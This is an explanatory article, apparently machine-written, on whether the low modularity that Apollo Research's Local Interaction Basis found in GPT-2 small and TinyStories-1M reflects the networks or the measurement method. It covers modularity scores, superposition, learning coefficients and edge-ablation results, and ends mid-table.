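# Whether low modularity in interaction bases reflects the networks or the measurement

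## What do modularity and an interaction basis mean?

Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained neural network's weights and internal signals to work out what the network computes. This is much easier if the network is modular, meaning that it divides into parts that do most of their computation internally and pass little information to one another. Researchers can then study one part at a time. Large networks have no obvious division of this kind, but one may exist and be hard to see in the usual coordinates, the individual neurons. An *interaction basis* is an attempt at better coordinates. It consists of a set of directions in each layer, chosen so that directions in different layers affect each other as little as possible.

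Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested one version of the idea in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They rewrote two toy networks and two small language models in a basis designed to bring out modules. The toy networks partly separated into modules, as hoped. In the language models, GPT-2 small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the connections stayed relatively dense, and the team found no evidence of modules.

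Four readings of this result are possible:

- The language models are densely interdependent, and no choice of coordinates would show modules because there are none.
- The models have modules, but the way the team built this basis mixes them together.
- The basis is adequate, but the graph drawn from it, or the score computed on that graph, is a poor detector of modules.
- The modules exist only among sparse features that outnumber the dimensions of a layer, so that no ordinary basis can separate them.

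More than one of these can be true. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the features outnumber the dimensions, but they also considered dense interdependence. In the companion theory paper *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued that training should favour modular networks, all else being equal, but conceded that the argument could fail if real networks have no modular solutions that perform well.

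### Activations, bases and superposition

A neural network passes information from layer to layer as lists of numbers, called activations. GPT-2 small carries a list of 768 numbers for each position in a text, and TinyStories-1M a list of 64. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A *basis* is a set of directions that serve as coordinates for that space. It has at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. The same point has different coordinates in different bases, just as a location on a map has different coordinates if someone turns the grid. Turning the grid while preserving all lengths and angles is a rotation, and it need not change what the network does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If any invertible transformation is applied to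 the vectors and its inverse to the weights that act on them, the coordinates change but the model behaves identically, so no basis is more correct than another. Neurons are different because an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately. This makes meaningful quantities somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In large language models, Elhage and colleagues found that neurons responding to only one thing are rare. Explaining why requires the notion of a *feature*, roughly a property of the input that the network represents. The term has no agreed definition, but Elhage and colleagues had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

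One explanation of polysemantic neurons is that they are misaligned with the features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees aligns each basis direction with a single feature.

The other explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than the layer has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. This happens even with three colours in a two-dimensional space. The arrangement is workable because few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually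 active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour. Along the two directions further away it registers at about −0.81, which a ReLU can discard. If two or three features are on together, the errors add up, but if that rarely happens, the network gains more than it loses. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

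Rotation cannot undo superposition, because two coordinate axes cannot line up with five feature directions. Giving every feature its own direction requires an *overcomplete* set, which has more directions than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of this possibility and the evidence for it, but chose to test the simpler assumption that an ordinary basis would do. They also wanted a bet that did not depend on what other groups in the field were trying, as they explained in the post that accompanied the two papers, Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis*.

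### From the Jacobian to a graph

Determining which direction affects which requires derivatives, not just activations. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of how much each output changes, for one data point, when each input changes slightly.

Suppose a layer with two inputs computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). No entry is zero, so both inputs affect both outputs and the layer looks entangled. Rotating the input coordinates by 45 degrees gives u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. In the new coordinates, y₁ = √2·u and y₂ = −√2·v. Each output depends on a single input, so the layer consists of two separate computations that were mixed in the original coordinates.

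This layer is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues showed that for linear layers their interaction basis always reaches this ideal, with each direction feeding exactly one direction in the next layer. Real layers are not linear, so their Jacobians depend on the input. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has derivatives of 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. A language model has a different Jacobian for every piece of text, but the same basis has to be used for all of them.

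An *interaction graph* summarises these tables. Its nodes are the directions in each layer, and each edge between two nodes in neighbouring layers has a weight that measures how strongly one affects the other across the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the weights with integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from zero to the actual activation. They then took the root mean square over the data so that positive and negative effects would not cancel. Two neighbouring layers with 768 directions each can have 589,824 edges between them. Researchers hope that in an interaction basis most of these weights will be close to zero and the remaining edges will fall into groups.

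### The modularity score

A *module* in such a graph is a group of nodes that interact much more with each other than with the rest. The clearest case is two sub-networks, each with its own inputs and outputs, with no edge between them. Real networks will have some edges between modules, so researchers need a measure of how modular a graph is.

Counting the crossing edges will not do. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, pointed out, putting every node into one group leaves no crossing edges at all and reveals nothing. What matters is whether fewer edges cross than one would expect by chance. The standard *modularity score*, Q, which Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004, is therefore the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected if edges joined nodes at random, with each node keeping its total number of connections. The form in *A Survey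 of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) is the easiest to use by hand:

Q = Σₖ (eₖₖ − aₖ²)

Here eₖₖ is the share of all edge weight that lies inside group k, and aₖ is the share of all edge ends that belong to group k, counting both ends of every edge. The term aₖ² is the probability that both ends of an edge would fall in group k if ends were paired at random.

Consider two layers of four directions each, and split them into two equal groups, so that each group has two directions from each layer. Suppose first that every direction in the first layer feeds only the two directions of its own group in the second. There are eight edges, four in each group. Then e is 4/8 = 0.5 for each group, a is 0.5, and

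Q = (0.5 − 0.25) + (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5.

Now let every direction feed every direction in the next layer equally. There are sixteen edges, of which four lie inside each group, so e falls to 4/16 = 0.25 while a stays at 0.5, and

Q = (0.25 − 0.25) + (0.25 − 0.25) = 0.

Between these extremes, Q is the share of weight inside the groups minus one half. If three quarters of the weight is inside the groups, Q is 0.25.

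The highest score two groups can reach is 0.5. With k equal groups and no crossing edges, the score is 1 − 1/k, so four perfect modules score 0.75 and ten score 0.9. In practice nobody knows the groups in advance, so an algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, define the modularity of a graph as this maximum over all divisions. For two layers in which everything connects equally to everything, the maximum is exactly 0.

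The layer with two inputs shows how much Q depends on the coordinates. If we ignore the signs of the derivatives, its graph has four equal edges and scores 0 in the original coordinates, but has two separate edges and scores 0.5 after the rotation, even though the function is the same. A low Q is therefore a fact about a network in a particular basis, and is a fact about the network itself only if no more modular description exists.

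### Sparse is not the same as modular

Three properties are easy to confuse here, partly because "sparse" describes two of them.

*Sparse activations* means few directions are active on any one input. *Sparse interactions* means the network needs few edges to keep its performance. *Modular interactions* means most edges, however many there are, connect directions in the same group.

Features that activate sparsely can still interact densely. The standard tool for finding sparse features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in an overcomplete set. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note that placing one such autoencoder before a layer and another after it gives sparse features on both sides, but the graph between them is still dense. Nothing in the autoencoders' training discourages a feature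 from affecting many features in the next layer. Farnik and colleagues had to add a separate penalty on the Jacobian to make the connections sparser.

Nor do sparse interactions bring modules. The table compares four ways of connecting two layers of 50 directions, with all edges of equal strength.

| How the layers connect | Share of the 2,500 possible edges | Best Q | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
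| Every direction feeds every direction | 100% | 0 | None |
| Two separate halves, each fully connected inside | 50% | 0.5 | Two |
| A ring: direction 1 feeds 1 and 2, direction 2 feeds 2 and 3, and so on, until direction 50 feeds 50 and 1 | 4% | 0.8 | None |
| A hub: one direction feeds all 50, the others feed nothing | 2% | 0 | None |

The two separate halves are modular without being sparse. The ring is sparse but has no natural parts, because every node has the same position as every other. One can cut it into ten arcs of ten nodes, but shifting every cut by one node gives an equally good division. The ring still scores high because the ten cuts break only 10 of its 100 edges, which leaves 0.9 of the edges inside the arcs, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance. The hub is even sparser than the ring, but its score is zero.

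So a high Q can mislead when a graph has very few edges. Bagrow (2012) showed in *Communities and bottlenecks* that trees, the sparsest connected graphs, can score close to the maximum although few people would call them modular. Random graphs can also score highly. According to Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, this happens because chance produces small clumps of edges, and a search over the enormous number of possible divisions can find the one that takes most advantage of them. According to bounds collected by McDiarmid and Skerman, the best Q for a large random graph where every node has three edges almost certainly lies between 0.667 and 0.790. With 100 edges per node, it almost certainly stays below 0.2.

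A Q of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable in a very sparse graph but a sign of real structure in a dense one, so comparing two bases by Q requires first checking how many edges each graph has. For the language models, Bushnaq and colleagues reported relatively dense interactions and an absence of modules, which are separate findings. A different basis could cut the number of edges in GPT-2 small tenfold and still leave something like a ring, with no modules. Conversely, the model could contain a few large modules, each so densely connected inside that counting edges would not reveal them.

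## How is an interaction basis built, and why was it expected to reveal modules?

The interaction basis comes from a theory about the *loss landscape*, the surface that shows a network's loss, or error, at every setting of its parameters. Training moves a network downhill on this surface, so Apollo Research reasoned that the surface must determine which features the network learns. Bushnaq and colleagues drew two logically independent conclusions from its shape: that training should favour modular networks, and that a particular change of coordinates should make a network's structure easier to see.

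### Degeneracy and the effective parameter count

Many different parameter settings can compute the same function. For example, an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, contains two matrices that affect the output only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. A network with this kind of freedom is *degenerate*. Degeneracy makes networks harder to interpret because their weights contain details that don't affect what they compute.

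Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, measures degeneracy by volume. Take a solution at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε. The *learning coefficient* λ is that power:

λ = lim d log V(ε) / d log ε, as ε → 0

A smaller λ means that more of the surrounding parameter space works almost equally well. With one parameter w and the loss w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this range is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Each further parameter of this kind adds another 1/2, and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Twice λ therefore counts the parameters that matter, and Bushnaq and colleagues call this the *effective parameter count*.

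They use two small loss functions to show how freedoms combine. The first has three parameters, but only one affects the loss:

L(w₁, w₂, w₃) = w₁²

The loss is zero whenever w₁ is zero, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃. The zero-loss settings therefore form a plane with two free directions, and the effective parameter count is 1.

The second has two parameters:

L(w₁, w₂) = w₁²w₂²

At the point (0, 0), one can change w₁ alone or w₂ alone and the loss stays at zero, so there again seem to be two free directions. But once w₁ is no longer zero, any change in w₂ raises the loss. The settings with zero loss therefore form a one-dimensional cross. Where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the volume is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The logarithm grows too slowly to change the power of ε, so λ is 1/2 and the effective parameter count is 1, which leaves only one free direction. The second derivatives at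 (0, 0) are all zero and would suggest a count of 0, which is why the theory works with volumes.

Bushnaq and colleagues adapted the standard theory to interpretability in two ways. They replaced the training loss with a *behavioral loss*, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original, because two networks can have the same average loss and still compute different functions. They also measured the slope of log V at a small but finite ε, because a trained network never sits exactly at a minimum. The choice of ε can change the parameter count. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01, the quadratic term dominates only at losses below about 10⁻⁸, so w counts as one parameter well below that level and as half a parameter well above it. They left open how to choose ε in general.

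### Why training might favour modules

The argument starts from the claim that training tends to find degenerate solutions. This has been proven, under certain conditions, for a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it with each data point. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), if two solutions have about the same loss, the gap between their log probabilities grows as the difference in λ times log n, where n is the number of data points. With a million data points, a solution with one fewer effective parameter is about a thousand times more probable.

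Real networks learn by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss from one starting point and does no Bayesian updating. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) still lists, among the questions for mathematicians to work on, which of the many algorithms that fit the data training selects. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) notes that there was little prior reason to expect gradient descent to tend toward degenerate solutions, although experiments increasingly suggest that it does. Larsson studied gradient descent with random noise and found a mechanism that would explain this tendency. For the loss w₁²w₂², whose minima form a cross, a process that starts on one arm should wander along it until it reaches the crossing, the most degenerate point, and stay there. Larsson derived this as the likely behaviour in the limit of small learning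 rates but did not prove that the process converges to it. The mathematics also requires smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

Experiments give some support to the role of volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examined the idea that training finds solutions that generalise well simply because they take up more of the parameter space. In binary networks, the advantage of gradient learning over drawing weights at random until they fit the data generally shrank as the dataset grew. This is what one would expect if volume explains much of the generalisation when data are plentiful, though the experiments did not measure modularity. The post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* disputes that the learning coefficient in the limit of infinite data controls generalisation in practice. This objection applies less to the finite-ε version, but the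 standard theorems concern the limit and do not directly cover that version.

The second step connects degeneracy to modules. Suppose a network consists of two modules, each with its own inputs and outputs and no connection between them. Its behavioral loss is then a sum, L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the modules' parameters. No term contains parameters from both modules, so nothing like the cross can arise between them, and their degrees of freedom add. If one module has 10 and the other 15, the network has 25. If the modules are connected, a harmless change in the first may alter a value that the second uses, so the 25 may not all be available at once.

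Real modules would exchange some information. Suppose one module passes a few variables to another. A free direction in the first module is certain not to interfere with the second only if it leaves these variables unchanged. Each variable adds a constraint, so modules that communicate through fewer variables should keep more free directions. A weak connection constrains less than a strong one, and the team's estimate of how much less led to the logarithmic edge weights in its later search for modules. All else equal, then, a more modular network has a lower effective parameter count, and training should favour it.

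The "all else equal" condition matters because the calculation holds the weights between modules fixed, at zero if the modules are separate. It does not count any free directions those weights have, which may interact with the free directions inside the modules. Weights between modules can make up most of the network's weights. If a square weight matrix connects two layers that each divide into two equal modules, half of its weights run between modules, and with ten equal modules, 90% do. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore did not conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts overall.

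Non-modular solutions may also be so much more numerous that the solution with the lowest loss and the lowest effective parameter count is typically non-modular. Bushnaq and colleagues raised this possibility, but knew of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an advantage that would offset the one they had described for modular networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports a related conflict. Its compositional solutions, in which each neuron specialises in one building block of the task, lie in flatter parts of the loss landscape than entangled ones, but become rare as the network gets wider. Training could therefore favour flat solutions and still produce mostly entangled networks. The argument makes modules in GPT-2 small plausible, but their absence would not contradict it.

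### From degeneracy to coordinates

A basis can remove some kinds of degeneracy. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the activation that enters the weight times the derivative of the output with respect to the unit that the weight feeds. A weight, or a combination of weights, can therefore be free either because the activation never varies or because the unit never affects the output. For example, if one direction of a layer is zero on all the data and the next layer has 768 units, 768 weights can change without affecting the outputs for those data.

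Bushnaq and colleagues identified a third kind of freedom. If two ReLU neurons always switch on and off together, they act as a linear block, so one can mix their weights and undo the mixing in the next layer. The interaction basis does not deal with this case.

The team had some reason to expect that removing degeneracy would also remove edges. For fully connected ReLU networks, it sketched a procedure that produces at least one missing edge for every effective parameter saved through redundant activations or synchronised neurons. This procedure is awkward to apply when the redundancy is only approximate, as it nearly always is in practice. The team proposed the interaction basis as a practical alternative, but gave no such count of missing edges for it.

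The interaction basis is derived from the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the behavioral loss, which shows how sharply the loss rises in each direction of parameter space. Each entry is an average over the data of two activations multiplied by two output derivatives. If activations and derivatives vary independently, and if different layers do not mix, the Hessian splits into two much smaller tables per layer, one describing how the activations vary together and the other how the outputs respond. The interaction basis makes both tables diagonal at once and drops the directions for which either is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues called the two independence assumptions strong, and suggested that doing without them might require an overcomplete basis.

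### The construction step by step

The method in the theory paper measures the effect of each direction on the network's final output. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) instead measures the effect on the next chosen layer, which is meant to make the connections between neighbouring layers sparse. Bushnaq and colleagues tried both versions, found similar results, and focused on LIB because it takes less compute.

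To build an interaction basis, researchers first choose the layers to include, for example those before and after each attention block, and then work backwards from the last one. In the last layer, they subtract the mean from the activations and rotate them into the PCA basis, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each earlier layer, let f be its activations and ĝ the activations of the next layer, already in the new basis.

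1. Subtract the mean activation f̄ over the dataset.
2. Compute G = (1/n) Σₓ (f − f̄)(f − f̄)ᵀ, the table of variances and covariances over n data points, and write it as UᵀDU. The rows of U are the PCA directions, and the diagonal entries of D are the variances along them.
3. Drop the directions whose variance is practically zero and rescale the others to variance 1, which gives f̃ = D^(−1/2) U (f − f̄). This rescaling is called *whitening*.
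4. For each data point x, compute the Jacobian J(x), whose entries are the derivatives ∂ĝᵢ/∂f̃ⱼ. Stack the Jacobians of all data points into one tall table, with one column for each direction of the current layer.
5. Compute M = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x) and write it as VᵀΛV. The rows of V are the *right singular vectors* of the tall table. The first is the direction with the largest average squared effect on the next layer, the second has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The diagonal entries of Λ are the sizes of these effects.
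6. Drop the directions with practically no effect and rescale the others by the square roots of their effects: f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V f̃.

The result f̂ then takes the place of ĝ for the layer before. Whitening makes the second rotation possible: activations that are uncorrelated and all have variance 1 stay that way under any rotation, so V can follow the Jacobians without undoing the first three steps. (The main text of the theory paper has the inverse of Λ^(1/2) in the last step, but its proof for linear networks and the tested method both use the version given here.)

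A small example shows what each step contributes. Four inputs feed two outputs:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₄, y₂ = x₁ − x₂

The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 4, 1 and 100, and x₄ always equals 7. The PCA basis of the inputs drops x₄ because it never varies, but ranks x₃ first even though neither output depends on it. LIB drops x₃ as well, because its column of the Jacobian is zero. In the output layer, PCA replaces y₁ and y₂ with their sum and difference divided by √2, which after centring are √2·x₁ and √2·x₂. In the input layer, steps 3 to 6 first shrink x₁ to variance 1 and then scale both remaining inputs by their effects, which gives √2·x₁ and √2·x₂ again. The original layer has five connections with non-zero weights, while the new basis has two, each linking one input direction to one output direction.

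G and M are averages over the whole dataset, so the method drops a direction only if it is unused on almost every input. It would keep a direction that matters only in French text. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) later looked instead for directions in weight space that a network needs on some inputs but not on others.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation for language models, because a direction at one position in a text can affect the next layer at every later position. For two layers of 768 directions and a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the full Jacobian has about 600 billion entries, nearly half of them zero because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. To reduce the computation, Bushnaq and colleagues took each direction of the next layer, multiplied its value at each position by a random sign (+1 or −1), added up the results and differentiated the sum.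 The squares of these derivatives are correct on average, because the cross terms between positions average to zero. They used one random set of signs per text and reported that the resulting error was typically small compared with the error from using a limited number of texts.

### Measuring the edges

The edges of the interaction graph use integrated gradients because an ordinary derivative can miss an input's effect. Suppose an output equals its input x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

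Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the derivative along the straight line from zero to the actual activations and multiplying by the activation:

Aᵢⱼ(x) = f̂ⱼ(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂ĝᵢ/∂f̂ⱼ dα, with the derivative taken at α·f̂(x)

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole value of the output. The edge weight is the root mean square over the data:

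Eᵢⱼ = √((1/n) Σₓ Aᵢⱼ(x)²)

In the earlier example with four inputs, the two remaining edges have weights of √8 ≈ 2.8 and √2 ≈ 1.4, the standard deviations of the two directions.

A separate post, Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, justifies this choice by listing properties that an attribution method should have. For example, the attributions should add up to the value of the output, and an input that doesn't affect the output should receive zero attribution. Four such properties leave only methods that average derivatives along some path from zero to the activations. According to a proof sketch in the post, a fifth property, that the method should behave consistently when the coordinates are rotated, leaves only the straight-line path. Such results depend on the exact list of properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn,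 2025) points to counterexamples to earlier claims of uniqueness, then proves uniqueness from other sets of properties. One commenter on the Apollo post rejected the requirement that attributions add up. The root mean square does not satisfy this requirement, but Apollo's researchers knew of no example where it gave an important connection zero weight in a well-chosen basis.

Apollo Research acknowledged that it had no principled way to choose the line's starting point. The team treated each bias, the constant that a layer adds to its inputs, as a connection from an extra input that always equals 1. A line that starts at zero scales this input along with the others. If the ceiling in the example is such an input, the output equals the ceiling all along the line, so the ceiling receives all of the attribution and x receives none. Treating biases this way also keeps the derivative of a ReLU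 layer constant along the line, so the edge formula reduces to the activation times the ordinary derivative. The team used this simpler formula as an approximation for GELU, the smoother activation function in GPT-2.

### What the method guarantees

The guarantee for linear networks, that each direction feeds exactly one direction in the next layer, has a short proof. Let W′ be the weight matrix between the last two layers after whitening the earlier one. Every matrix has a *singular value decomposition*, W′ = AΣBᵀ, where A and B are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ is diagonal. Whitened activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the covariance table of the last layer is W′W′ᵀ = AΣ²Aᵀ. PCA in the last layer therefore finds the rotation A, and the new coordinates there are

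ĝ = AᵀW′f̃ = ΣBᵀf̃

The Jacobian is ΣBᵀ, so M = BΣ²Bᵀ. This makes V equal to Bᵀ and Λ^(1/2) equal to Σ, and step 6 gives

f̂ = ΣBᵀf̃

The two are identical. The same reasoning applies to every earlier layer, so the whole network becomes a set of parallel lines that pass the final outputs along unchanged.

This holds for any weights, including random ones, because every matrix has a singular value decomposition. It shows that LIB can undo mixing that comes only from the choice of coordinates, but not that training produces modules. Linear networks are also a limited model of degeneracy. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that their learning coefficient is always half the number of independent constraints that a solution places on the parameters, whereas in other networks it can be lower. For example, the loss w⁴ places one constraint on w, but its learning coefficient λ is 1/4 rather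 than 1/2.

Another guarantee does extend to nonlinear networks. If we transform a layer's activations with an invertible matrix R and apply the inverse of R to the weights that read them, LIB gives the same directions, apart from possible changes of sign. Whitening removes all of R except a rotation, which turns M along with the activations, so the singular vectors still give the same directions. However, if two directions have exactly the same average effect on the next layer, any rotation of the pair is equally valid. The last layer is also an exception because the method does not whiten it, so the units of the outputs still matter. Outside these cases, a dense graph cannot result from an unlucky choice of starting coordinates.

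For nonlinear layers, the interactions are not guaranteed to be sparse, let alone modular. Bushnaq and colleagues note that singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions for a single data point. For a whole dataset, they describe the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians as a guess at the best basis and did not prove that this basis always gives the sparsest interactions.

A layer with two whitened inputs and one output shows the difficulty. Let y be the larger of x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and let the inputs be spread evenly in all directions. Then y depends only on x₁ for half of the inputs, and only on a direction 45 degrees away for the other half. For either half alone, some rotation makes y depend on a single coordinate. LIB must use one rotation for both halves, and averaging the Jacobians puts its first direction, u, midway between the two directions, at 22.5 degrees. If v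 is the perpendicular direction, y = 0.92u + 0.38|v|, so both u and v affect y on practically every input.

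## What did the tests on toy networks and small language models find?

The theory does not guarantee sparse interactions in nonlinear networks, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured how sparse they were. They compared LIB with the PCA basis on a transformer that does arithmetic, an image classifier, and the language models TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small. Only LIB uses Jacobians, so if the two bases give equally dense graphs, using Jacobians has not made the interactions sparser.

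### The edge-ablation test

The team counted how many edges in the interaction graph a network needs to keep its performance. They did this by *edge ablation*, which means removing edges and measuring how much worse the network gets. Counting all the edges would not be informative, because hardly any edge weight is exactly zero.

To remove the edge from direction j to direction i in the next layer, the researchers run the layer twice. In one run, they set j to zero, which is its average value, and keep only the resulting value of i. In the other, they leave j unchanged and keep the values of every next-layer direction except i. They then pass the combined values through the rest of the network.

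A layer that computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ turns the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 into the outputs 4 and 2. Removing the edge from x₁ to y₂ changes y₂ to −1 and leaves y₁ at 4. Later layers then receive the pair (4, −1), which the intact layer would produce only from the inputs 1.5 and 2.5. If such inputs never occur in the data, later layers may respond in ways they never normally would. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged this risk, which most methods that alter activations share.

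When the researchers remove many edges at once, they may need a separate run for each direction in the next layer, because each direction can require a different set of inputs to be zeroed. They rank the edges by weight, remove the smallest first, and search for the fewest remaining edges that keep performance above a chosen threshold. This gives an upper limit on the number of edges needed, because if the weights are a poor guide to importance, a different selection would maintain that performance with fewer edges. The test also treats each pair of neighbouring layers separately, so it does not show how a network would perform with all its layers pruned together.

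### Modular addition

The first network is a one-layer transformer that uses 128 numbers to represent each position. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. The team trained five copies on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, starting each from a different random point, or seed. All five learned to answer every pair correctly.

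The task makes a good test because earlier research had worked out how such networks tend to solve it. They place each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and add the angles. For every possible answer a, the network computes something like cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113), which is largest when a is correct. The frequency k is the number of trips around the circle as a number rises from 0 to 113. Networks usually use several frequencies and add up the results. Computations at different frequencies should be largely independent, so each frequency is a natural candidate for a module.

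At a threshold of 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention, LIB needed fewer in three networks and PCA in two. Other thresholds gave similar results. The paper gives exact counts for one network, where LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP. Two layers of 128 directions can have 16,384 edges between them, so each count is less than 1% of the possible edges.

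LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that have no effect. The researchers checked the first 25 directions between attention and the MLP in each network for ones with incoming edges but no outgoing edges. They found 14 in the PCA bases and 3 in the LIB bases. Just before the network's output, PCA kept many more irrelevant directions, but the team called this failure "in some sense trivial" because only a weight matrix follows, and one could run PCA after that matrix instead.

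LIB did not separate the frequencies better than PCA. The team took the ten most important directions in each layer and counted those with more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency. Across the five networks, LIB had 74 such directions and PCA had 68. LIB's lead came from one network, where it had 13 and PCA had 5. In the other four, PCA did equally well or slightly better.

The team looked for modules with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method that searches for the division of a graph with the highest modularity score. In one network, the modules it found mostly matched the frequencies, chiefly 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked this network because it was the simplest of the five. They had also tuned the *resolution*, a number that multiplies the chance term in Q. Lowering it from the default of 1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty on large groups,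 so the algorithm returns fewer and larger modules. In the other networks the modules were less clear-cut, and the team concluded that the algorithm did not reliably work as intended.

Researchers know roughly what the modules should be in modular addition, but the procedure recovered them convincingly only in a hand-picked case. If the same procedure finds no modules in GPT-2, that is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 has none.

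### Image classification

The second test used small networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each network has two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The five copies classified between 46.6% and 48.4% of test images correctly, not much better than the 41% that a linear classifier achieves from the raw pixels. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, do far better, but the team did not adapt LIB to them. The team expected its own networks to rely on crude cues such as colour and brightness.

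Here LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the network that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, whereas the two hidden layers have 3,600 connections between their neurons.

The graph of this network also contained a path of unusually strong edges from the pixels to the output, passing through one direction in each layer. These directions distinguished animals from vehicles. The measure of separation was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen vehicle above a randomly chosen animal (or the reverse, depending on the sign). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The full network scored 0.946, and the single LIB direction in the final layer scored 0.932. PCA spread the same distinction over several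 directions.

The label "animal" or "vehicle" accounted for only 54% of the variance along the direction, so the rest could be noise or a second function. To test this, the researchers replaced the direction's value for each image with the average value for the image's true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The replacement gives the network part of the right answer, so some improvement is unsurprising. But the result shows that later layers use this direction as a signal about animals and vehicles, and that most of the variation the replacement removed was not improving accuracy.

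This is the best evidence in the paper that LIB can isolate a meaningful computation. However, the team found the path by looking at the graph and reported no modularity score for it. One strong path also doesn't show that the whole network divides into modules.

### How many edges do the language models need?

TinyStories-1M has eight layers and GPT-2 small has twelve. For both, the threshold was a rise of 0.1 in the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means this probability typically falls by about 10%.

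Bushnaq and colleagues called this increase relatively large and the threshold arbitrary. For comparison, nanoGPT's *Reproducing GPT-2*, a guide to training such models, lists losses on the same kind of web text that the team used. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.12, and GPT-2 medium, with nearly three times as many parameters, has 2.84. A rise of 0.1 is more than a third of that difference. A stricter threshold would require more edges.

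Even with this generous allowance, the team could remove only 80% to 95% of GPT-2's edges across the attention and MLP layers, in either basis. Such percentages can mislead. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SCALAR*, a later benchmark of interaction sparsity, that adding inactive features lowers the percentage of edges needed without making the graph any simpler. The number of edges per direction is easier to interpret.

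Two layers with 768 directions each have 589,824 possible edges between them. Keeping 5% of these leaves about 29,000 edges, or 38 per direction, and keeping 20% leaves about 118,000, or 154 per direction. The figure of 768 is approximate because the team joined some parallel activations into longer lists to rewrite the model as a strict sequence of layers. Longer lists would mean more edges per direction at the same percentage.

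| Network | Performance to be kept | Edges needed between two layers (LIB) | Edges per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, one seed | 99.9% accuracy | 133 across attention, 82 across the MLP | About 1 |
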